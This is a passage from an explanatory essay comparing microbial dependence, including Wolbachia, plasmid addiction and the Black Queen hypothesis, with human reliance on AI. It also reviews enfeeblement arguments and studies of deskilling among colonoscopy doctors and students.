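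The other two strains make their absence harmful in a different way. When a male that carries one of them mates with a female that lacks it, about 78% of the fertilised eggs fail to produce an adult. Females that carry the strain avoid this loss, so they leave more offspring and the strain spreads, even if it doesn't benefit the wasp.

A benefit from wAtab3 is also hard to find. Kremer, Voronin and colleagues (2009) report in *Wolbachia Interferes with Ferritin Expression and Iron Metabolism in Insects* that *Wolbachia* neither helps nor harms the wasp in other aspects of its life history. They found one possible benefit under stress. When the wasps developed in fly larvae that had eaten extra iron, the number that reached adulthood fell by half with *Wolbachia* and by nearly four-fifths without it. This might be a real benefit, or another sign that the wasp's body has adjusted to its bacteria.

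The wasp's ancestors must have made eggs unaided, and Dedeine and colleagues considered several ways in which it could have lost this ability:

- **Poison and antidote.** The strain leaves a poison in every egg, and only offspring that inherit the strain get the antidote.
- **Decay.** The bacterium could do part of the work of egg production, so the wasp's own genes for it broke down, much as in a Black Queen loss. In fruit flies, another *Wolbachia* strain does restore egg production to females with certain mutations.
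- **Compensation.** The wasp's genes changed to counteract something the bacterium does, and now work properly only when it is present.

Later work suggests that the wasp became dependent by compensating for the effects of *Wolbachia*. Some cells in the ovary have to die for eggs to develop. *Wolbachia and the insect immune system* describes a proposed sequence in which the wasp responded to infection with more cell death, *Wolbachia* suppressed it, and the wasp then evolved a stronger death signal to offset this. In this account, the signal is too strong without the bacteria, and the eggs fail. Kremer and colleagues cite a study that found far more cell death in the ovaries of females treated to remove the bacteria. The dependence is probably recent, since no other species in the genus has it, and its strength still varies. *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory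 symbiosis* reports that treated females from a French population make no eggs, while those from a Canadian one make a few that abort.

If compensation is the right explanation, the wasp's dependence consists almost entirely of the harm it would suffer by losing its partner. That dependence is probably permanent, because the wasp's own genes have changed. If the poison explanation is right, those genes are intact, and the wasp could still escape by evolving resistance.

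*Wolbachia* has little scope to exploit the wasp's dependence, though, because it reaches the next generation through the wasp's eggs. A strain that made its host lay fewer eggs would usually reduce its own numbers too.

### Genes that kill the cells that lose them

Many bacteria carry plasmids, pieces of DNA separate from the chromosome. When a cell divides, one daughter cell sometimes does not inherit the plasmid. Some plasmids carry a pair of genes, one for a toxin and one for an antitoxin that blocks it. As *A mathematician’s guide to plasmids* explains, the antitoxin breaks down faster than the toxin, so the cell has to keep making it. A daughter cell without the plasmid starts with some of both but cannot make more. The antitoxin runs out first, and the toxin kills the cell.

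*Post-segregational Killing and Phage Inhibition Are Not Mediated by Cell Death*, a 2018 article, disputed that the toxin kills cells, citing little evidence of cell death at natural toxin levels. Fraikin and Van Melderen (2024), in *Single-cell evidence for plasmid addiction mediated by toxin–antitoxin systems*, then observed the toxin killing cells. They made a plasmid visible with a fluorescent protein and followed about 30,000 cell divisions with the toxin–antitoxin pair *ccd* on the plasmid and about as many without it. Cells lost the plasmid 31 times with *ccd* and 29 times without it, so the genes act on cells that have already lost the plasmid rather than preventing the loss.

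Since such losses are rare, the researchers also engineered bacteria to cut up their plasmid on command. Losing a plasmid with *ccd* reduced the number of viable cells by 68%, while losing one without it did no harm. The cells divided normally for about two hours before the toxin took effect and damaged their DNA. In 19 of the 41 losses observed under the microscope, cells repaired the damage and grew again. Six other toxin–antitoxin pairs were deadlier, leaving between about 0.01% and 4% of the cells alive.

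Even *ccd* is enough to keep a plasmid common. Fraikin and Van Melderen tested a version of the plasmid that lacked its normal means of reaching both daughter cells. After 40 generations, only 11% of the bacteria still had it, compared with 66% when *ccd* was added.

The toxin–antitoxin pair gives the cell nothing it needed before the plasmid arrived, so the resulting dependence comes only from the harm of losing the plasmid. *The plasmid-host fitness landscape*, a 2026 review, calls this strategy "coercive". A plasmid may also carry useful genes, such as those for antibiotic resistance, but the toxin works with or without them.

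Larger cells may depend on bacteria in a similar way. *Bodo saltans (Kinetoplastida) is dependent on a novel Paracaedibacter-like endosymbiont* (Midha, Rigden and colleagues, 2021) describes a single-celled organism that eats bacteria and hosts another kind inside its cell. The resident bacterium seems to offer little, since it lacks most of the pathways for the nutrients that *Bodo* cannot make. Yet when the researchers tried to remove it with antibiotics, *Bodo* died within a day. It did not starve, because its prey resisted the drugs. One of the drugs also had no significant effect on two related species without resident bacteria, which suggests that this drug did not kill *Bodo* directly.

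The resident bacterium has three groups of genes that resemble toxin–antitoxin systems, and Midha and colleagues suggest that these keep *Bodo* dependent. But the experiment did not show the toxins acting on *Bodo*, and it would have had the same result if *Bodo* had instead adjusted to the bacterium over time, as the wasp may have done.

### What limits the supplier

A dependent organism is safer if it can penalise a supplier that performs badly. Legumes such as soybeans do this to rhizobia, bacteria that live in root swellings called nodules and supply the plant with nitrogen. In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003) replaced the nitrogen around the roots with argon, so the rhizobia had none to supply. These rhizobia reproduced about half as much as those in normal air, apparently because the plant reduced their oxygen. The same thing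 happened when the researchers treated single nodules. Each nodule is a separate compartment, so the plant can penalise one without harming the rest. *Prochlorococcus* has no comparable way to single out the microbes that fail to remove peroxide.

An organism can also choose a good partner, but both choice and punishment seem to require telling good partners from bad. *Extrafloral-nectar-based partner manipulation in plant–ant relationships* (Grasso, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2015) describes how acacias might keep good partners without being able to tell them apart. Some ants live on acacias without defending them. Plentiful nectar makes defending ants more active and aggressive, which helps them exclude the others. In one comparison, defending ants occupied more than 90% of the plants from high-reward species, while non-defending ants occupied half the plants from low-reward species.

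There is a limit to how far a tree can exploit its ants. Although each worker may be unable to leave, a tree that produces little nectar risks ending up with the wrong ants, and may get less from the right ones. González-Teuber, Silva Bueno and colleagues (2012), in *Increased Host Investment in Extrafloral Nectar (EFN) Improves the Efficiency*, found that more nectar brought more ants and better defence against both plant-eating animals and nectar thieves.

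A partner that supplies little may be bad at the job rather than exploiting the organism that depends on it. *Cheaters must prosper* (Jones, Afkhami and Akçay, 2015) reviewed several of the best-studied partnerships between species and found many reports of poor partners, but very little evidence from survival and reproduction that any were cheaters.

Even a helper that leaks can eventually get something back if it comes to depend on a function that its beneficiary performs. Hesse and O'Brien, borrowing a phrase from Morris, say such helpers make beneficiaries "earn their keep". Gude and colleagues add that such an exchange lasts only if the partners can exclude those that take without giving.

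The helper loses its own independence in return, because it now suffers if its partner dies. Mutual dependence restrains both sides, but not always equally. If one partner could find a replacement in a day and the other would need a year, the first can still demand more.

### How much can a supplier charge?

Economists have studied the same problem between firms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printer who has installed a press to serve a publisher for $5,500 a day. The next-best customer would pay $3,500, so the publisher can demand a discount of up to $2,000 a day, and the printer does better to accept than to leave. Economists call this hold-up. Here the customer exploits the supplier, but a supplier can exploit a customer in the same way. Hold-up becomes possible once one side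 has committed itself, so the firms need to protect themselves beforehand, with a long-term contract or by merging.

The same reasoning gives a ceiling on what a supplier can charge a dependent party, whether that is a microbe or the customer of an AI company. For an organism, the price is whatever it gives up to keep the supply, such as food, protection or some of its growth. The most a supplier can charge is the smallest of three amounts:

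ceiling = min(value of the function, cost of self-supply, rival's price)

Suppose the function is worth 10 a day.

| Situation | Cost of self-supply | Rival's price | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability kept, no rival | 3 | none | 3 |
| Ability lost, no rival | impossible | none | 10 |
| Ability lost, one rival | impossible | 4 | 4 |

Losing the ability to self-supply raises the ceiling by 7 if there is no rival, but by only 1 if there is. Economists call the best the dependent party can do by leaving its outside option, and the supplier can take only what exceeds it. This option is worth 7 a day if the dependent party can supply itself at 3, 6 if it has to use a rival at 4, and nothing if it has neither.

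The supplier may receive much less than the ceiling, because it also loses if the exchange ends. If providing the supply uses 1 unit a day and the two sides split the gain equally, the supplier receives 2, 5.5 and 2.5 units a day in the three situations. A helper that only leaks what the other organism needs receives nothing in return, however high the ceiling is.

The formula assumes that leaving a supplier harms the organism only through the loss of the function. If leaving does additional harm, the most a supplier can take rises by the amount of that harm, and it can exploit the organism even if the function it supplies has no value. A plasmid with toxin genes is in roughly this position. It can slow a cell's growth and still persist, because a cell that loses the plasmid fares even worse.

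The formula also assumes that the dependent party can switch at once, but finding another supplier or regaining the function takes time. This delay can matter more than the rival's price. If a supplier cuts off a function worth 10 a day and replacing it takes 30 days, the dependent party loses 10 × 30 = 300.

A slow replacement also lets the supplier charge more than its rival. Suppose the dependent party needs a function worth 10 a day for 100 days, and the rival charges 4 a day but takes 30 days to reach. Leaving gives 30 days of nothing and then 70 days at a gain of 6, for a total of 420. Staying with a supplier that charges p a day gives 100 × (10 − p), which is more than 420 as long as p is below 5.8. If the function is needed for 1,000 days, this ceiling falls to 4.18, because the 30-day gap matters less. If it is needed for only 30 days, the rival would arrive too late to help, and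 the ceiling is 10.

Losing a function does the same harm whether the supplier withholds it or fails, so a helper with no leverage can still do great harm by disappearing. If the dependence is obligate, multiplying the function's value by the time it is missing understates the loss. In the 2011 experiments, almost nothing was left of one *Prochlorococcus* strain by the third day, so a new helper arriving then would have had few cells left to help.

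## How well does the hypothesis describe people who hand tasks to AI?

The Black Queen hypothesis describes people's incentives better than it describes how they lose abilities. Someone who leaves a task to AI saves effort at once, and if enough people do the same, a community can lose its reserve of a skill without anyone wanting it to. But people lose skills through disuse and lack of teaching rather than mutation. Companies also sell AI and control who gets it, whereas microbial helpers mostly leak what their neighbors use. The supply of AI can grow while human ability shrinks, so the losses may not stop where they would among microbes. No published work seems to apply the hypothesis to AI by name. The comparison extends the theory, and experiments on bacteria are not evidence that it holds for people and AI.

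| Black Queen term | Microbes | People who use AI | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Removing peroxide | Diagnosing illness, writing programs | Good for narrow tasks |
| Cost | Iron, nitrogen, energy | Years of training, daily effort | Good |
| Saving | Follows from losing the gene | Begins before the skill fades | Partial |
| Loss | A gene stops working | A skill fades, or nobody teaches it | Partial |
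| Supplier | A neighbour acting for itself | A company selling a service | Poor |
| What spreads the loss | Faster reproduction | Competition, habit, schooling | Partial |
| What stops the loss | Helpers become scarce | Possibly nothing | Poor |

### Skills fade, or nobody learns them

A microbe has to lose *katG* to save the iron, but a doctor who lets AI read X-rays saves time from the first day, while still able to read them. Losing the skill later saves only the practice needed to keep it. The doctor is more like the *E. coli* that reduced the expression of its adenine genes, getting most of the saving while keeping the ability. But a gene with reduced expression can stay intact for many generations, while a skill fades without practice. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI and deskilling, describes the loss of skill as gradual and a matter of degree.

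Someone who never learns a skill saves much more time than a trained worker who stops practising it. Suppose training takes four years of a 40-year working life, and staying in practice takes one hour of a 40-hour week. A trained worker who stops practising saves 2.5% of working time. A beginner who skips the training also saves the four years, for a total of about 12%. If relying on AI makes the work 5% less valuable, the saving (B) is greater than the loss (C) for the beginner but not for the trained worker. If every beginner skips the training, and beginners replace the fortieth of the workforce that retires each year, half the workforce will lack the skill after 20 years, even though no trained worker has lost it.

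Beginners may also miss the training without choosing to. The researcher Matt Beane told Communications of the ACM that AI lets senior engineers work faster but can hold back younger colleagues, who learn by working with experts. In the 2012 equations, the mutant gets both the saving and the harm, whereas here senior engineers get the saving while younger colleagues and future employers bear much of the harm. A skill can therefore disappear even when the total harm exceeds the total saving.

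Human genes could in principle also change. *Pan-Evo*, an article on the evolution of information, suggests that selection might act against brain functions that AI performs, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and a large head makes birth riskier, but it estimates that this could take thousands of generations. Until then, children would still be born able to learn whatever their parents had stopped doing, unlike the aphid symbiont *Buchnera*, whose offspring do not inherit the ability to perform the functions it has lost.

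### What spreads the loss

A loss-of-function mutation spreads only by reproduction, which would take more than a century in the *katG* example, but a firm can copy a rival's use of AI within months. The rival's old methods can disappear without anyone going out of business. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that competition pushes firms to automate decisions even where the consequences are serious. A firm that pays people to stay in practice has higher costs than one that doesn't, at least until the AI fails.

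A person can also come to depend on AI through habit. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) sets out a simple model in which someone can either work out an answer or ask a machine, which takes less mental effort but is less likely to give a good answer. Relying on the machine makes the person less efficient at working alone, so working alone takes more effort and the person asks the machine more often.

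Relying on AI for a task can be hard to reverse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes alone and 50 with AI, including the time to fix the AI's mistakes. The person uses AI, loses practice and comes to need 90 minutes alone. If the AI then gets worse, so that the task takes 80 minutes with it, the person still saves time by using it. Before losing practice, the person would have gone back to working alone.

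Some users believe they are losing skills by relying on AI. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see their dependence on AI, one participant reported that their coding skills had begun to atrophy as they spent more time reviewing code than writing it. Another said they turned to chatbots "too quickly", even though they knew that doing the work themselves would probably be better for them. These are self-reports, which are weaker evidence of skill loss than a test would be.

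### Foresight and the shared reserve

Natural selection cannot prepare microbes for a failure that has not happened yet, but people can foresee one and spend resources preparing for it. Some are at least worried. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

People who worry about depending on AI do not always change their behavior. EDUCAUSE Review's *GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* describes students who know they depend on AI tools but feel unable to stop. Even someone with perfect foresight and self-control may let a skill decline if the loss would mostly harm other people.

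Suppose ten hospitals serve a region, and each spends 1 unit a year to keep its doctors able to work without AI. The AI fails once every 20 years. In each failure, a hospital that kept this ability prevents harm worth 60 units, 10 to its own patients and 50 to patients elsewhere. Averaged over 20 years, each hospital's ability is worth 3 units a year to the region but only 0.5 to its own patients. A hospital that counts only its own patients therefore gains 0.5 units a year by giving up the ability. If all ten give it up, they save 10 units a year in total, and the region loses protection worth 30 units a year.

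Of the conclusions about microbes, this one applies best to people who hand tasks to AI. It requires only that whoever maintains the reserve bears the whole burden and gets just part of the benefit. It holds whether the ability disappears by mutation or disuse, and whether the supplier leaks the function or sells it.

Unlike microbes, hospitals can agree that two of them will keep the ability and the other eight will help pay for it. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) makes a similar point with a comparison to democracy. Citizens can leave lawmaking to representatives as long as enough citizens can still understand, criticise and replace them. Similarly, not everyone has to be an expert in AI, but some people need to be able to build the systems, others to interpret them, and those affected to challenge them.

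Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* offers a reason to worry less. It draws on the philosopher Andy Clark, who argues that the brain is good at using whatever help its surroundings offer, wherever the work happens. If turn-by-turn directions are always available and rarely wrong, a driver with a phone gets there as well as one with a good sense of direction. This argument fits the 2012 equations but, like them, leaves out rare failures. The driver is still right to rely on the phone if those failures are rare and mild enough.

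### A service that someone controls

AI companies have leverage over their users because they can close accounts, raise prices or change what their AI will do, so the claim that a helper has no leverage does not apply to them. Open-weight models are an exception because their developers publish the files needed to run them. The developers can stop releasing new versions but can't take back the copies people already have.

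A company provides AI largely because customers find it useful and pay for it, whereas microbial helpers help others incidentally. The company's role is therefore closer to cooperation as Hesse and O'Brien define it. Cooperation in this sense does not imply goodwill, and a cooperator can still push for terms that favor itself.

Payment also changes the condition under which a loss spreads. If P is the price as a share of what the user produces, dependence pays only when

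B − P > C

A user who saves 10% by handing a task to AI and pays 4% for the service gains only if the other losses from relying on it are below 6%. A high price therefore slows the loss of skills. But a supplier can charge little while its customers can still do the work themselves, then raise the price once they can't. An organism that helps others by leaking what it makes can't set a price this way.

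Some of the work AI users do leaks, meaning that it also benefits other users. Suppose a few users check a service's answers carefully and report the mistakes, and the company fixes them for everyone. Checking takes effort, and other users benefit without doing it, so they are tempted to leave it to the careful users, who are then helpers in nearly the original sense. This may be the closest match to the Black Queen hypothesis, though nobody seems to have tested whether users behave this way.

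### The losses may not stop

Among microbes, the loss of a function stops when the helpers that still perform it become scarce. This limit may not apply to people who hand tasks to AI, because the AI does not come from the people who are losing the skill, so their losses need not reduce the supply.

Suppose giving up a skill saves 10% after paying for the AI. If the AI does 85% as well as a trained person, C is 15% and nobody gains by giving up the skill. If it improves to 95%, C falls to 5% and everyone gains. With a leaky function, the first people to give up the skill would reduce the supply until C rose to 10%, and some people would keep it. With AI, the last person to give up the skill gains as much as the first. The money from new users may also pay for a better system. The biological parallel is *katG*, which *Prochlorococcus* could lose entirely because other species supplied enough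 of its function.

Two things could still slow the loss of human skills. First, if employers need work that AI does badly, a shortage of trained people will raise their pay and make training worthwhile again. This response would be slow because training experts takes years, and it would weaken as AI improved. Second, AI has learned much of what it does from human work, so a shortage of experts could make later systems worse. But existing systems would keep working, and developers can train new ones on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass a test.

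People may also fail to notice a shortfall. A microbe short of a nutrient grows more slowly whether or not anything detects the shortage, but a patient may not learn of a wrong diagnosis for years, and the doctor may not see the mistake. Grey and Segerie suggest that people who rely on AI can lose the ability to recognise bad advice. They would then keep relying on AI even when C was greater than B.

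### Arguments about enfeeblement

Writers on AI risk have reached similar conclusions without drawing on biology. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the danger "human enfeeblement" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As Rousse (2026) recounts in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Russell feared that people would gradually lose the knowledge needed to maintain their civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Russell's proposed remedy is partly cultural, because it requires people to value autonomy and ability for their own sake.

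*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes how people and institutions that become worse at making decisions could cause a disaster by mismanaging dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. It recommends tracking abilities such as attention span, numeracy and working memory so that a widespread decline would be noticed. Microbes have no equivalent of this tracking, which would help with shortfalls that individual users cannot see.

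Grey and Segerie's version is the closest to the Black Queen hypothesis. They argue that enfeeblement builds up through choices that are each rational for the person making them, and that each choice makes it slightly harder to act without AI, until going back becomes practically impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to institutions, but adds that the loss of human influence would have to be extensive and permanent to count as an existential risk. The Black Queen comparison supports Grey and Segerie's claim that sensible choices can add up to dependence. It doesn't show that the dependence must become irreversible, since even *Prochlorococcus* partly made up for its loss when its helper did less.

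AI may also replace too much at once for the comparison to hold. The hypothesis deals with the loss of one function at a time and assumes that the rest of the cell works as before. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) argues that earlier tools fitted this pattern, since writing replaced some memory and calculators replaced arithmetic, but that AI can replace judgement. If so, people could lose the judgement they need to decide which tasks to hand over. The argument concerns what AI can do, though, and many people still use it for narrow tasks.

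Rousse argues that people losing knowledge is a smaller danger than people ceasing to care about things. Rousse regards caring as a set of skills that need practice. These include turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words others can act on, and committing to a project without knowing how it will turn out. If AI drafts people's arguments and always recommends the best option, they get less practice at both.

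Rousse's argument suggests a limit to the Black Queen comparison. *Prochlorococcus* is protected no matter which cell removes the peroxide. But if a commitment is valuable partly because the person made it themselves, an AI cannot supply that part of the value, and C stays above zero however good the AI is. Rousse makes a philosophical argument and does not measure whether AI users care less.

### Could people and AI become one individual?

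Some biologists have asked whether dependence on AI could go further than the Black Queen hypothesis describes. *Prochlorococcus* depends on its helpers, but each species still reproduces separately. In a few cases, such as the merger that gave our cells their mitochondria, separate organisms have become parts of a new individual that natural selection acts on as a whole.

Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that outside conditions can start such a change before the partners are suited to it. In an experiment that illustrates this, researchers grew equal mixtures of two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green, in 60 small wells. The mixtures looked yellow. Every two days the researchers took samples from 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds of choosing wells at random, the faster-growing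 green strain had taken over every community, but both strains survived when the researchers chose the yellowest wells. Selecting whole communities overcame the faster strain's advantage, although neither strain had evolved to cooperate.

Rainey imagines a society in which everyone carries an AI device, and each child receives one with the algorithms of the parents' devices. Pairs of person and device would then differ from one another, and a child's pair would resemble the parents' pairs. If some pairs left more children than others, selection would act on the pairs and make the person and the device more dependent on each other. Rainey worries that someone could set up such a system to manipulate people.

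*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) applies the idea to AI that does not reproduce but spreads through institutions and shapes how people live. In the extreme case, people would supply energy and reproduction, while AI would coordinate memory and decisions. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists growing dependence among the early signs of such a change. It also quotes Hochberg's view that the change would not necessarily be threatening, because earlier mergers produced more complex and stable forms of life. However, a merger can be stable and still leave its members worse off.

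If people and AI became parts of a new individual, having made AI would not guarantee people control of it. Rainey (2026) makes this point in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, which asks how something that a lineage produces, such as a tool, could become part of a new individual. When two microbes merged, one became the mitochondria and the other gave rise to the cell's nucleus, which came to control them. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's paper sets out conditions for such a change and does not predict it.

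Dependence alone would not meet those conditions, because the combination of people and AI would also have to produce offspring that resemble it. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that the combination would not automatically become a single mind either. For example, a navigation system can become indispensable to a driver and remain an outside aid.

Businesses might meet the conditions sooner than families, because they don't have to wait for human generations. Rainey's 2026 paper suggests that a firm could store its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system, then copy that system to start new firms that recruit new people. Competition would favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably. Those firms would probably hire and keep people who followed the AI's routines, whether or not they could do the work without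 it.

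## Do people lose abilities that AI supplies?

People who let AI do their practice for them usually learn less than people who practise without it. Students who had AI do their homework fell well behind, while students who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. It is less clear whether people lose skills they already have. In one study, experienced doctors found fewer growths in the bowel after their clinics introduced AI. Two longer studies found no such decline, but no study has followed anyone through a whole career.

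### Three effects that look alike

Someone who does badly without AI may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may still have it but use it less carefully while AI is around. Only the first is deskilling in the strict sense. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully can resume the next day, but a student who never learned algebra has to learn it from the beginning.

| Effect | Example | Comparison that would reveal it |
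|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | A doctor can no longer spot a growth | The same people unaided, before AI and well after it, alongside people who never used it |
| Never learning it | A student cannot solve an equation | Learners who practised with AI and learners who practised without it |
| Using it less while AI is around | A doctor waits for the AI to point | The same people during a period of AI use and some time after it ends |

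A drop in performance when people stop using AI does not by itself show any of these effects. Suppose a person scores 60 on a test alone and 90 with AI. If they later score 60 without AI, their score has fallen by 30 points but they have lost no ability. If they score 50, they have lost 10 points of ability, not 40. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls the gap between scores with and without the tool the "tool-removal cost" and warns that it does not measure skill loss. To find a lasting effect, Trattner recommends testing people later, without AI, on new problems.

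The findings also depend on whom researchers compare people who use AI with. Someone who practises with AI may learn more than someone who does not practise, but less than someone who practises alone. Neither result would mean that they had become worse than when they started.

Some effects appear too quickly to be a loss of skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues describe randomised trials in which people did arithmetic or reading comprehension, some of them with AI. Those who then lost access to the AI did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. They had used the AI only briefly, so they can hardly have forgotten how to do arithmetic. They may have become less willing to struggle with a hard problem, but the trials do not show how long the effect lasts. However, Trattner cites a 2024 experiment by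 Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people with a series of decisions, and the researchers detected neither harm nor benefit once the AI was removed.

### Experienced doctors

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

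After its introduction, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so some colonoscopies were still done without it. The researchers compared those from the first three months with colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. Allowing for chance, the fall of 6 percentage points could have been as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5.

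On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A trial that compared only these days with the days without AI would have credited the AI with a gain of about 3 points. Yet both figures are below the 28.4% from before the clinics had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, by comparing it with doctors whom it had made worse. (The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance, however.)

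The study had no comparison clinics that went without AI, so anything else that changed over the same months could explain the fall. On 1 January 2022, for example, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

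They adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. The clinic with the highest detection rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, about 12 points, so its earlier rate might have been unusually high by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The number of advanced adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, did not change.

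Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using AI on other days and may have paid less attention on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was on. They also argue that the performance of doctors this experienced was unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. The same argument makes it less likely that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas.

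In a 2025 letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to others, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining. This resembles how the bacteria turned a gene down while a partner supplied its product. Practising less does little harm while the AI works, but a hospital still needs doctors who can notice when it fails. In a published reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive.

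*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across. Mori had also worked on the earlier Polish study.

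| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was clearly better or worse than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, since the doctors there were still using AI when the researchers measured them.

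This is good evidence against a large, lasting loss, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to about 5 percentage points. They also got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. On average, their last stage came about 17 months after their first. Three of them performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last stage.

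*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) describes a three-year Japanese study at a hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. The study compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to 2,356 done without it on similar patients. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others stayed about the same.

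Here too, the doctors could have improved for other reasons. The hospital did not assign patients at random, and no beginners took part. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

Doctors in Japan alternated between working with and without AI for much longer than those in Poland, so the Japanese result is evidence against the idea that alternating always makes doctors worse. This makes it more likely that something particular to the Polish clinics, such as the change in patients, explains at least part of the fall there.

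The Japanese data may instead show that AI harms detection while it is running. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing attention to tiny growths. The hospital did not assign patients at random, so the rooms without AI may also have had more patients with cancer.

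### Students who hand over the practice

There is stronger evidence that learners can fail to acquire a skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, then took a test without help. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints without revealing answers, and some with no AI.

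KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems correctly and did about as well on the test as those without AI. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

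The students were learning the material during the sessions, so their lower scores mean that they learned less, not that they lost an ability. The test came soon after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the gap lasted. The hint-giving version prevented this harm but didn't improve test scores, even though students who used it solved far more problems in practice. Good results with AI are therefore a poor guide to what someone has learned. They seem to have misled the students too, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

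Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed a much larger group for much longer, using 30 months of records on 26,811 students at nine secondary schools in a Chinese county. About 80% of the students had started using AI by June 2025, at different times. The researchers compared the change in each student's results after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among students who never used it.

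After about six months, the AI users' homework scores had risen by 18%, and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Entrance exam scores fell more slowly, but after two years they were 24% lower for high school and 18% lower for college.

Entrance exams cover several years of lessons, so the effect on scores takes longer to build up. Suppose an exam covers three years equally, and a student learns 20% less from every lesson after starting to use AI. The exam score would be about 3% lower after six months of AI use and about 13% lower after two years. The measured falls were larger. Strömberg and colleagues suggest this may be because students who miss earlier material also get less from later lessons.

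The losses were concentrated among the 81% of AI users who probably had AI do their homework. These students finished it much faster than even the fastest students without AI, and still got high marks. The other users spent about as long on homework as non-users did, and their exam scores fell only slightly. The two groups had similar results before they started using AI.

But students chose whether to use AI, and reported afterwards when they had started. A student who was losing interest in school might start using AI and also stop studying. Strömberg and colleagues reply that large falls were very rare without AI. Only five non-users' scores fell by more than 20% in six months. The two-year estimates are less certain, because few students were using AI before 2024. The effect may also be shrinking. After five months of AI use, students' exam scores were about 25% lower in early 2023, but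 about 16% lower by June 2025.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) supports the same conclusion with data from an online mathematics platform. It covers millions of answers from the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that students could easily give to AI with problems that they could not, and supervised with unsupervised work. AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained.

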